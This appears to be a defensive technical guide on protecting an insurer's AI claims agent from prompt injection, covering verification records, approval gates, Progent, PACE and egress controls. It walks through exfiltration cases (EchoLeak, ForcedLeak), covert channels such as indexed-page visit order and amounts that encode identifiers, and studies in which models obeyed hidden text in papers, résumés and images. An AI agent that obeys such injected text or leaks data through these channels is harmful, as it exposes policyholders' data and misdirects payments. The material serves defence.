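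Every later tool reads the caller's verification status from the session record, and no tool has an input that lets the model report that the caller passed. An impostor might convince the model that a colleague verified them last week, but the tools would still refuse access to the policy. Amit recommends this approach for business decisions generally, with each tool checking the facts directly in the database.

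The session record also has to specify what the caller may see. The software would open a policyholder's own policies once they are verified, but it might return only whether the borrower has cover if the caller is a mortgage lender.

Sending a code to the phone on file helps against an impostor who has bought stolen personal details, because those details don't include the code. It fails if the impostor persuades the policyholder to read the code out. A passed check on an ordinary call is therefore weak grounds for redirecting $18,400.

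### New payees and addresses

Some legitimate requests arrive in untrusted content, such as a policyholder's letter giving a new address or asking the insurer to pay the contractor directly. The letter's wording can't prove who sent it.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any system that decides from text alone, without knowing who wrote it. If *p*<sub>L</sub> is the chance that it accepts a legitimate record and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance that it accepts an attacker's, then

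*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *d*

where *d* is the largest difference, over every possible test of the text, in how often the two kinds pass. The reason is simple. The system's decision is itself a test of the text, so it can't separate the two kinds better than the best test does. If *d* is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine letters must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A thief who copies a genuine letter and changes only the account number brings *d* close to zero.

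The insurer therefore needs information from outside the letter. The letter can start the process, but confirmation has to come through a contact already on file:

1. The agent reads the letter and calls a tool that opens a change request. The tool stores the new account number but doesn't touch the payment system.
2. Ordinary code pauses payments on the claim and looks up the policyholder's phone number and email address as they stood before the letter arrived.
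3. The code sends a fixed message to both. It gives the claim number and the last four digits of the new account, and asks the policyholder to log in and accept or reject the change.
4. If the policyholder accepts, the code updates the payee and records who accepted and when. If nobody answers within ten days, the request goes to a handler.

The model doesn't choose which contact details to use or what the message says, so a phone number in the letter has no effect. A thief might change the email address first and the payee a week later. To prevent this, the code can ignore contact details less than 30 days old and confirm a new email address by phone. A policyholder who has lost both the old phone and the old email account will have to prove their identity to a handler in some other way.

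Someone who controls the policyholder's email account can still accept the payee change, and a contractor may talk the policyholder into accepting it. Narisetty and colleagues object to any defence that asks the user to confirm an action, because it gives the attacker a person to deceive and wears that person down with requests. They consider the deepest open problem in the field to be tasks in which untrusted text has to cause an action. Their objection to confirmation has less force for payee changes, because most policyholders would see such a request only once or twice in the life of a policy.

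### Guidewire's approval gate

An approval gate makes an action wait until an authenticated person accepts it. Guidewire publishes a sample gate for its claim summary agent. The model reads demand letters, medical reports and notes, then produces a summary, a recommended action and an estimate of the claim's cost. Code sends the case to a person if the recommended action is "settle" or the estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

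Code applies this rule, but the model supplies both inputs after reading the untrusted documents. Hidden text in a letter could lead the model to recommend closing the claim and to estimate the cost at $500. Neither condition would then hold, so the sample would close the claim without asking anyone. This falls short of Guidewire's own guidance, which requires human approval for any action that modifies a record or updates a claim's status.

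The gate still catches the most obvious theft. An attacker who wants a settlement needs the model to recommend one, and that recommendation triggers human review however low the estimate is. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay. The code checks for the exact word "settle", so a recommendation to "pay in part" could get past it unless other code restricts the model to a fixed list of actions.

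The approval needs protection too. In the sample, it arrives as a second request to the same service, containing the claim number, a session identifier and the word "approved". The sample leaves out how the service checks who sent the request. An insurer would have to accept approval only from a logged-in employee with authority for that amount, and only for the payment the employee saw. If the amount or the payee changes afterwards, the code should require a new approval.

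The insurer can compute the trigger from the requested action and core-system data instead.

| Request | When a person must approve it |
|---|---|
| Pay | This payment plus all earlier payments on the claim exceeds $10,000 |
| Pay | The payee or the policyholder's contact details changed in the last 30 days |
| Close or deny | Always |

The amount of a payment may also come from a hostile document, but understating it gains the attacker nothing because it only makes the payment smaller. An understated estimate can let a large payment through. Counting earlier payments stops an attacker from splitting a large sum into small ones. Under these rules, the $18,400 for the burst pipe would need approval whatever the estimate contained.

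The model's opinion can still be useful for adding approvals. If the model flags a possible injection, the code can send a $900 payment to a handler for approval. If an attacker suppresses the flag, the ordinary rules still apply to the claim.

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves requests all day may stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness.

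Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic that gives stronger evidence. Testers received 1,053 dangerous commands among the prompts and blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic published the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also approving computer commands, and a claims handler may spot a strange payee more easily. But the fall within a session should still concern an insurer that plans to make approval its main safeguard. If handlers caught 5% of 20 fraudulent payments, 19 would go through.

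The classifier was tested on a fixed set of dangerous commands, and filters that did well on fixed sets have done badly against attackers who adapt, so its result doesn't show that an insurer can leave approvals to a model. In its guide, OpenAI accepts using review models for advice, but not as the only protection against an effect that must never happen automatically.

Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. People may read more closely when a request covers a whole piece of work, though plans also give them more to disagree with. An insurer could ask a handler to approve the full settlement once, on a single screen showing the amount, the payee and any recent change to the payee. Code should fill in that screen from the core system, because a manipulated model could write a reassuring explanation.

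### Rules for each task

Fixed rules suit repetitive claims work, but a general office agent may get a different task every few minutes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary code enforce them. A rule names a tool and the values that tool may receive, such as payments of up to $25,000 on one claim. The code blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

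The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It may propose new rules as the agent learns more, but by then an attacker's text can influence it. A program called an SMT solver therefore compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), so that they allow nothing the old rules refused. Any other change needs approval. If an attacker's text in an estimate led the model to propose a rule allowing a change of payee, the solver would detect the extra permission.

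On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and left the agent about as useful as before. The researchers assumed a careless user who approved every update that expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates expanded permissions, so Progent would need fewer approvals than requiring approval for every action.

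Progent assumes that the user is honest, so it wouldn't stop an impostor caller from changing the payee. It also doesn't protect against attacks that use only permitted actions or that change only what the agent writes.

An insurer can write the rules for its main jobs by hand instead of having a model write them. Progent supports fixed rules that the code checks first and that no task can override. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. For example, a rule that limits a payment's amount but not its recipient allows a payment to anyone.

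### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three of AgentDojo's four settings with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They used the benchmark's standard attack and wrote an adaptive one designed to fool the model that writes the rules, by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The figures are averages of three runs.

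| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The average combines very different results across settings. Progent cut the number of completed tasks by about half in the Slack and office settings but did not reduce it in the bank setting, which is closest to claims work. However, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model also wrote the rules, which may explain why its task completion fell so much when GPT-4o's had not.

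The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but that may be weak evidence for Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think the softer wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions, or one optimised by computer against the defence. The test covered eight user tasks per setting and one weak model. The work is not peer-reviewed, and its authors' company builds agent security tools.

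### Tracking where a permission comes from

Progent checks the values in a tool call but not where they came from, so it treats an account number the same whether the policyholder or the contractor supplied it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that information. Its software creates permissions only from the authenticated user's request, so text from a model or document cannot widen them. Before each call, the software checks for a path from untrusted or private data to a harmful effect. It also compares the call's concrete effects with the permissions, including their limits on purpose, record, budget and expiry.

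The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. An attacker that kept adapting its text succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could plausibly be as high as 11%.

The researchers tested a looser version than the one they proved secure. It can let through a call that the path check has blocked if the permission check approves it, and it can repair a call without checking the result again. Separate tests of the two checks on a selection of AgentDojo tasks show why. The agent completed 76.8% of ordinary tasks with no defence, 64.6% with the permission check alone and only 13.6% with the path check alone. Either check alone stopped every attack in that selection. An insurer that can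 build only one would do better to start with the permission check.

PACE's results also show that one benchmark can establish little about a defence. In the same study, attacks got past Progent in 8.8% to 46.4% of cases on MCPTox, a benchmark that puts the hostile text in tool descriptions.

### Permissions lost when context is compressed

When a long conversation fills the model's context, many agents have a model summarise the earlier turns and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it. A system that uses the latest user message to determine what the user has authorised will then take its permissions from the summary.

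In one test, a user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as fact and contained no instruction. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent's rules were written from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed it. The summarising models flagged injected instructions in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged a false account number.

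The failure can occur only if the software writes new rules for each request. Progent's own code writes them once per session, which avoids the problem but makes the agent much less useful. With rules fixed at the first request, the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when it got new rules.

To fix this, Fei and colleagues give the agent and the authorisation code different inputs. The agent continues from the summary, while the code receives the user's original messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the software added on arrival. The code permits nothing if a message is missing, altered or out of order. In 40 replayed attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. A few sets of rules would still have allowed the attacker's payment, because the user's request had not specified the recipient.

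On a claims line, the tags would prove what a caller said but not who the caller was. The insurer can store the identity check result and the date the policyholder confirmed a payee in fields in the core system that only its own code can write. The agent's note that a verified policyholder asked for direct payment would then not affect whether the insurer sends the money, however many times a model had summarised it.

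## Restricting where data can leave

Code that authorises payments doesn't stop the agent from leaking a record it has read. To settle the burst-pipe claim, the agent has to read the policyholder's address, the policy and the correspondence, and hidden text in the estimate may lead it to pass them on. The insurer therefore also has to restrict egress, meaning any path by which data can leave its control, including the agent's own replies. Egress is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to limit, since a claims agent has to read both private records and untrusted documents.

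OpenAI tells security teams that permission to analyse customer records is incomplete without a limit on where the data can go. Once a stranger has read a customer's address, the disclosure can't be reversed, whereas a bank may be able to recall a payment of $18,400.

### Seven paths

| Path | Control | Where the insurer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Recipients fixed to contacts on the claim | The mail service, which looks up the address itself |
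| Web requests | An allowlist of sites | A network proxy that carries all the agent's traffic |
| Links and images in the agent's answers | No automatic loading, and links only to listed sites | The program that displays the answer |
| Inputs to outside tools | A fixed set of fields, filled from the claim record | A gateway between the agent and the supplier |
| Logs | Masked identifiers, and entries displayed as plain text | The logging software and the log viewer |
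| Letters | Standard wording, with the address from the core system | The letter-printing system |
| Reply to the caller | Only the verified person's record | The tools, before the model reads anything |

The email tool in the water-damage example accepts any address. A safer tool accepts only a role on the claim, such as policyholder or contractor, and has no field for copies or a different reply address. Hidden text can still make the model call the tool, but the model cannot enter an outsider's address.

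This works only if the agent can't edit the contacts. In August 2025, Salesforce changed two actions in Agentforce, its software for customer-service agents, so that someone has to confirm each update to a customer's contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* presents the change as a protection against prompt injection. The change would offer little protection on a claims line if the caller were the one confirming, since an impostor would approve the update.

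Fixed recipient lists also fail to stop an attacker who is a contact on the claim, as may happen in insurance. For example, a contractor's estimate could lead the agent to email the policyholder's correspondence to the contractor, and the address check would allow it. The system therefore also needs to limit what the agent can send to each role. The contractor might receive only a standard message with the appointment and the approved amount.

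The network should enforce the allowlist for web requests, because an agent that can run commands might bypass an allowlist in its own software. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can defeat higher-level controls. The proxy should refuse to look up the names of unlisted sites, since the lookup can carry data out in the name itself.

An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out. Every request includes the full address of the page, and the site's owner can usually see that address in the site's logs. If the agent adds a policy number to the end of an address, it sends that number to the site. When the agent visits a contractor's website to check whether the contractor exists, the contractor may be reading those logs. The insurer can avoid the visit by checking a register instead.

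Images in an answer can leak data in the same way. To display an image from another site, a handler's browser sends the image's address to that site without a click. A link normally needs a click, but many chat programs fetch linked pages to show a preview. PromptArmor notes that data can therefore leave as soon as the agent replies. In Slack, software that posts a message can turn off its link previews, a remedy Willison (2024) passes on in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. An insurer whose agent posts claim summaries in a team chat should turn these previews off.

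An outside tool receives whatever the agent puts in its inputs. A service that supplies storm records needs only a date and a postcode, so the gateway can copy those two values from the claim and reject anything else. If the service has a free-text field for "reason for request", the agent could put the whole claim file in it.

Data can also leave through logs, which are easy to overlook because they seem internal. PromptArmor describes a tool for checking customers' identities that read personal data together with material scraped from the web. An injection in the scraped material made the model produce a malicious image, which the application blocked. But blocked output often still goes into a log. If an engineer investigates the alert in a viewer that loads images, the engineer's browser makes the request that the application prevented. Logs may also go to an outside monitoring company.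 OpenAI's guide recommends recording the destination of each tool action but removing or minimising sensitive content.

The insurer's printing system can send standard letters immediately and hold any letter with free text until a handler has read it. Telephone replies can't be held this way because the caller is waiting. In a cascade, where the model writes a text reply that is then converted to speech, software could search the text for other customers' details before reading it aloud, but it might miss an address that the model describes without stating. A speech-to-speech model produces audio directly, so the software has even less to check.

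The limit on telephone replies therefore has to come earlier, in what the tools return to the model. Once the software has verified a caller, the tools should return only that person's record. Returning the whole claim file would still give the model too much, because the burst-pipe claim also contains the neighbour's details and the contractor's bank account.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security research group Aim Labs got data out of Copilot by sending an employee one email.

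Microsoft's injection detector let the email through because the email's instructions seemed meant for the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It put sensitive data from the rest of its context in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then tried to load.

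Two controls should have stopped this last step. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The list left out the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams address, where a service would fetch a page from any other address included in the request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

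Ravia found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but unlike the Teams relay, it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral likewise attribute the leak to several bypasses used together.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or files it had retrieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. The public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates from 11 June and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia doesn't say which of the weak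 points Microsoft closed.

The discoverers' accounts disagree about whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so. Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* mentions that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Even if that setting would have worked, a claims department could hardly use it, because most of the emails it needs to process are external.

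### ForcedLeak

The security firm Noma found ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce that depended on a permitted site nobody was maintaining. An outsider put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and an agent followed them when it processed the enquiry. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the agent could be led to put customers' email addresses into an image request to the attacker's server. The flaw also exposed data in the customer database more generally.

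Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the request, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who then registered that domain would receive anything an agent sent there.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025. On 8 September, 17 days before the flaw became public, Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted URLs, the only addresses to which Agentforce and its Einstein agents can send output. Salesforce also took back control of the expired domain. In the statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce said the list would ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated" through prompt injection, but this holds only if every address on the list is safe.

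### When an allowed destination is unsafe

In both cases, the browser contacted only sites that the list permitted. An allowed destination is safe only as long as no attacker can read what arrives there, either directly or through a service that passes it on.

Who receives data sent to an approved address can change even if the list doesn't. A repair network that the insurer approved in 2023 may close in 2025 and let its domain expire. A trusted site may also redirect visitors elsewhere, so a proxy has to check each address in the chain, not just the first. A relay like the one in Teams is harder to handle because the forwarding happens inside the trusted service, where the insurer's proxy can't inspect it.

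Other destinations are unsafe from the start because outsiders can open accounts on them. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites where the public can post content. A wildcard entry allows every address with the same ending, so one entry for a file-sharing company could admit the pages of all its customers. The EchoLeak list was hard to review because it had more than 40 entries, including several wildcards, and about a third were repeats.

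OpenAI applies the same test to actions in other companies' apps. It advises administrators not to enable an action that writes data, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. For example, a contractor can log in to a shared repair portal and read a note the insurer's agent leaves there, even though writing the note might look like internal record-keeping.

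The insurer should record who can read what arrives at each destination, whether the service forwards requests, and when someone last checked. It can also test the controls by asking the agent to send an invented customer record along each path and checking whether it arrives. OpenAI's guide recommends running a response drill that includes an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy.

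### OpenAI's checks on links

A site list works badly for a general assistant, which may have to open pages anywhere on the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking the exact address instead. An independent crawler records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can load an address automatically if the crawler has recorded it. If not, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the address after seeing a warning.

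An address already on the public web probably wasn't created to carry a particular user's secret. If hidden text makes the agent add a policyholder's bank details to a web address, the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded the resulting address before. A familiar domain wouldn't help the attacker, because the whole address has to match one the crawler has recorded.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a mechanism that tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in OpenAI's research tool. Showing the actual data helps a person judge the transfer better than a general warning would. But if a claims agent works overnight, nobody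 is available to confirm a transfer, so the insurer would have to block it or hold it in a queue.

The address check still lets small amounts of data out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker who owns a website with many indexed pages could assign each page a letter or digit. The order in which the agent visits the pages would then spell out the data, even though every address was already public. The post suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address more than once in a session, which would limit this method but not stop it. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and so may not apply it to their products. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of the check.

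### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so the browser makes no live request that an attacker could read. The mode also turns off features for which OpenAI can't give strong guarantees. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, these include deep research, agent mode and downloading files for analysis, and ChatGPT may not show images in its answers.

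Lockdown Mode has large gaps for a company that connects ChatGPT to its own systems. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, and administrators have to decide which apps and actions to leave on. An insurer could turn on Lockdown Mode and still let the assistant send email through a connected app. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has separate settings for permitted sites and request types. On personal and small-business accounts, users can switch the mode off for a single chat.

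OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hidden text from causing a wrong answer, and that data might still leave through apps or unforeseen combinations of features. The mode is also meant for staff who use ChatGPT, so an insurer that builds its own claims agent has to add its own restrictions.

Salesforce has since made a similar restriction the default in a newer product. According to its *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant removes web addresses from its output until an administrator adds them to the trusted list. The instructions use Google Docs as an example of a site to add. Anyone can create a Google document, so an insurer should check what an outsider could receive there before adding the site.

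Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw of this kind, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft had fully mitigated it by the time it published the notice, and customers did not need to do anything. An insurer that relies on a vendor's outbound controls may therefore learn about a gap only after the vendor has closed it.

### How much a narrow answer can carry

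An insurer can also restrict the form of an agent's output, as typed extraction does. An answer chosen from *N* possibilities can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information.

Suppose the agent gives each claimant one of three recommendations (approve, approve in part or refuse) and a whole-dollar figure from $1 to $1,000,000. Each answer is then one of 3,000,000 possibilities and can carry about 21.5 bits. A nine-digit identifier, such as a US Social Security number, has a billion possible values and needs about 30 bits, so it would take two answers, which can carry 43 bits together, to leak one.

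An attacker with two claims could therefore try to make the agent encode someone else's identifier in the two results. Neither result would look like an identifier, so a filter that searched outgoing messages for nine-digit numbers would find nothing.

| Output the attacker can see | Possible answers | Bits | Outputs needed for a nine-digit identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1.0 | 30 |
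| One of four claim statuses | 4 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Three-way recommendation and an amount up to $25,000, in steps of $100 | 750 | 9.6 | 4 |
| Three-way recommendation and a whole-dollar amount up to $1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 21.5 | 2 |

An email with 1,000 characters of free text, by comparison, could contain 100 such identifiers with a space after each. Rounding the amount and lowering its maximum significantly reduces how much data each output can carry, with little effect on an honest claimant. If ordinary code calculates the amount from checked prices, the model chooses only the recommendation, and the attacker needs 19 outputs to send one identifier.

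These are upper limits on how much data the outputs can carry. The model might encode the data incorrectly, and a handler would probably question an offer of $734,205 for a burst pipe. The attacker also has to get the agent to read the victim's record and then see the answers.

The same calculation applies to the indexed web pages that Embrace The Red describes. If the agent can choose among 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each visit carries about 5.2 bits. With 1,000 pages, each visit carries almost 10 bits, and three visits are enough to leak a nine-digit identifier.

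Narrow outputs protect much better against bulk theft than against the theft of one person's data. An attacker who wants the neighbour's number needs only two claims. At that rate, stealing an identifier for each of the 200,000 customers would take 400,000 claims, which is more than 33 years' worth even if the attacker could somehow see the results of 1,000 claims a month.

The insurer has to keep the number away from the model to protect the neighbour. PromptArmor recommends a Salesforce setting that masks sensitive data by replacing it with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. Because the model receives only the placeholder, it can't encode the number in anything. The software can put the real number back when a form needs it, but only after checking the recipient.

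### What the restrictions cost

An allowlist often affects legitimate contractors first. A small plumbing firm may be new, trade under a name that differs from its register entry, or use a free email account. If 15% of 1,000 monthly claims involved a firm the software couldn't match, and a handler spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take 25 hours a month. Policyholders with water damage would also wait longer.

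Limiting the agent to fixed recipients causes similar problems. A policyholder in hospital may ask the insurer to write to a daughter who isn't on the claim, and the agent would have to refuse until someone adds her. Holding free-text letters for review could delay a reply to the neighbour's lawyer, whose letter gave the insurer 30 days. The printing system could put letters with deadlines at the front of the queue, using a deadline field that a handler has checked.

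The lists also need regular upkeep. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when Salesforce announced the enforcement, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. That pressure gives administrators a reason to add a broad wildcard instead of listing each domain. Approval fatigue is one of OpenAI's reasons for not relying on strict site lists in ChatGPT.

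An insurer can reduce this work by giving each agent its own list. The agent that summarises claim files for handlers needs no web access or email, and the payment agent may need only the core system. Entries, like tool grants, can also expire after about six months unless their owner renews them. Otherwise, an abandoned domain could still be on the list when someone else registers it.

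## Claim and underwriting decisions that rest on untrusted documents

A handler deciding whether to pay an $18,400 claim for a burst pipe has to rely on what other people wrote. The policyholder describes the loss, the contractor prices the repair, and an engineer working for the insurer gives an opinion on the cause. If software kept the contractor's estimate from affecting the decision at all, the insurer couldn't settle the claim.

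Suppose the policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The engineer found corrosion and old stains, suggesting the pipe had dripped for months, but the contractor's estimate contains hidden text instructing the agent to omit this finding. The agent has only the three tools that read this claim, read its policy and propose a status. It proposes "approved" and explains that the pipe burst suddenly. The handler reads the explanation and pays. Every tool call was permitted, no data left the company, and a person authorised the payment.

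Controls on an agent's actions don't stop an untrusted document from distorting what the agent writes about a claim or application, and CaMeL is not designed to prevent this. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more agent-written text.

The risk of an incorrect summary is easy to overlook when deciding where a person must check the agent's work. Guidewire gives developers four questions for this and concludes that a read-only summary agent "passes all four". One is whether an incorrect output would cause measurable business or legal harm. In the example, an incorrect summary would cost the insurer $18,400. Guidewire also warns in the same guidance that a summary with an invented premium or coverage status can cause real harm.

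### Hidden text in scientific papers

Like claimants, researchers who submit papers gain if the reader approves them, and some suspect that the reader will paste the paper into a chatbot. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with white or tiny text addressed to AI reviewers. Fifteen asked for praise or acceptance. The other three listed strengths to emphasise and told the model to present any weaknesses as minor and easily fixed. A contractor could hide similar instructions in a claim document, so that the AI summary mentions an engineer's doubts but misleads the handler by presenting them as minor.

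Lin searched for known phrases and treats 18 as a lower bound because authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a neutral trap wouldn't need to.

The manuscripts don't show whether the hidden text worked. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 conference papers with and without a short instruction placed before the text. An instruction to be favourable raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, and one to be unfavourable cut it to zero. Human reviewers had given positive scores 43% of the time. Several models accepted more than 90% of papers without any injection, so an insurer should also check whether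 its agent approves too many claims without an attack.

Three of the models barely reacted, but they also often gave ratings that weren't on the required scale. Keuper suspects that models are easier to manipulate if they follow instructions precisely, which also makes them useful for filling in a claims form.

The injections had little effect on the models' summaries of the papers, by a rough measure of similarity in meaning, but they changed the lists of strengths and weaknesses. A claims agent might likewise summarize the facts fairly and then make a manipulated recommendation. The measure could also miss the omission of a single sentence, which may be enough to get a claimant the decision they want.

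Hidden text can also make a model find fewer faults. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three small, older models reviewed versions of a urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. White text praising the paper raised recommendations to accept it from 0% to nearly 100%, and the share of reviews that found every flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Even when told to be strict, two of the models still recommended acceptance every time. The third recommended minor revisions instead but gave higher scores than before.

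This is similar to asking an agent to find problems in a claim, though the study used only one base paper. The models tested obeyed the hidden text even after detecting flaws, so a claims agent could report the corrosion correctly and still recommend payment.

### Advertisements, medicine and hiring

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported that a scam web page selling "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI advertisement checker approve the page. Some of the hidden text claimed a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, much as a hidden line in an estimate might claim a handler had approved the price. An advertisement checker resembles a claims agent more than a paper reviewer does, because it decides whether a stranger can make money. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which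 such an attack worked against a checker in use.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection with medical images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, which is relevant to claims that rest on photographs. They gave four models images of 18 confirmed cancers and ran 594 attacks, each with an instruction in the prompt or in an image to report that the organ looked healthy. The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without the injected text and 57% to 92% with it. Very small or pale writing also worked on some of the models. A label in a photograph of the pipe could plausibly have a similar effect, but these models date from 2024 and newer ones may resist better.

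Injections succeeded more often in another medical study, but that study is less relevant to claims documents. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) got unsafe recommendations from three small models in 102 of 108 simulated patient conversations. They put the injections in the patient's own message, as malicious code in a browser might, which a contractor who sends an estimate can't do. Some of the injections were fabricated studies and guidelines, though, and a claimant could attach a made-up manufacturer's report on pipe failures.

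The best evidence of how ordinary people hide injections in documents comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden injections in 1% of résumés. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction. Most were lists of skills or invented experience, meant to be read as facts about the applicant.

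The best models now resist injected instructions much better than those in the tests above, but that wouldn't help if an estimate contained white text stating that a licensed plumber had confirmed a sudden burst, because that is a factual claim, not an instruction. Underwriting applications resemble résumés even more closely than claim documents do, since applicants describe themselves to win a favourable decision. An applicant might add a hidden line stating that a factory has sprinklers.

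*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-promoting text worked best when candidates were similarly qualified, and could sometimes lift a weaker candidate near a decision boundary. Similarly, the most vulnerable insurance claims are probably the borderline ones, where a burst pipe and a slow leak are both plausible. In the study, the benefit shrank quickly as more candidates used the text, because they were competing for the same places. Insurers don't have that protection because they decide claims one at a time, so 50 contractors could manipulate their estimates without reducing one another's chances.

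A document may not need hidden text to influence the decision. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. A policyholder who has a chatbot polish an honest account of a leak may gain a similar advantage. The insurer can't treat good writing as an attack, so it has to make the decision depend less on how well a claim is written.

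### Checks on the burst-pipe claim

In the estimate, the contractor could charge $25,000 for work worth $18,400, state falsely in the visible text that the pipe burst overnight, or hide an instruction telling the agent to omit the engineer's finding. No single check catches all three before payment.

| Check | Hidden instruction | Inflated price | False cause |
|---|---|---|---|
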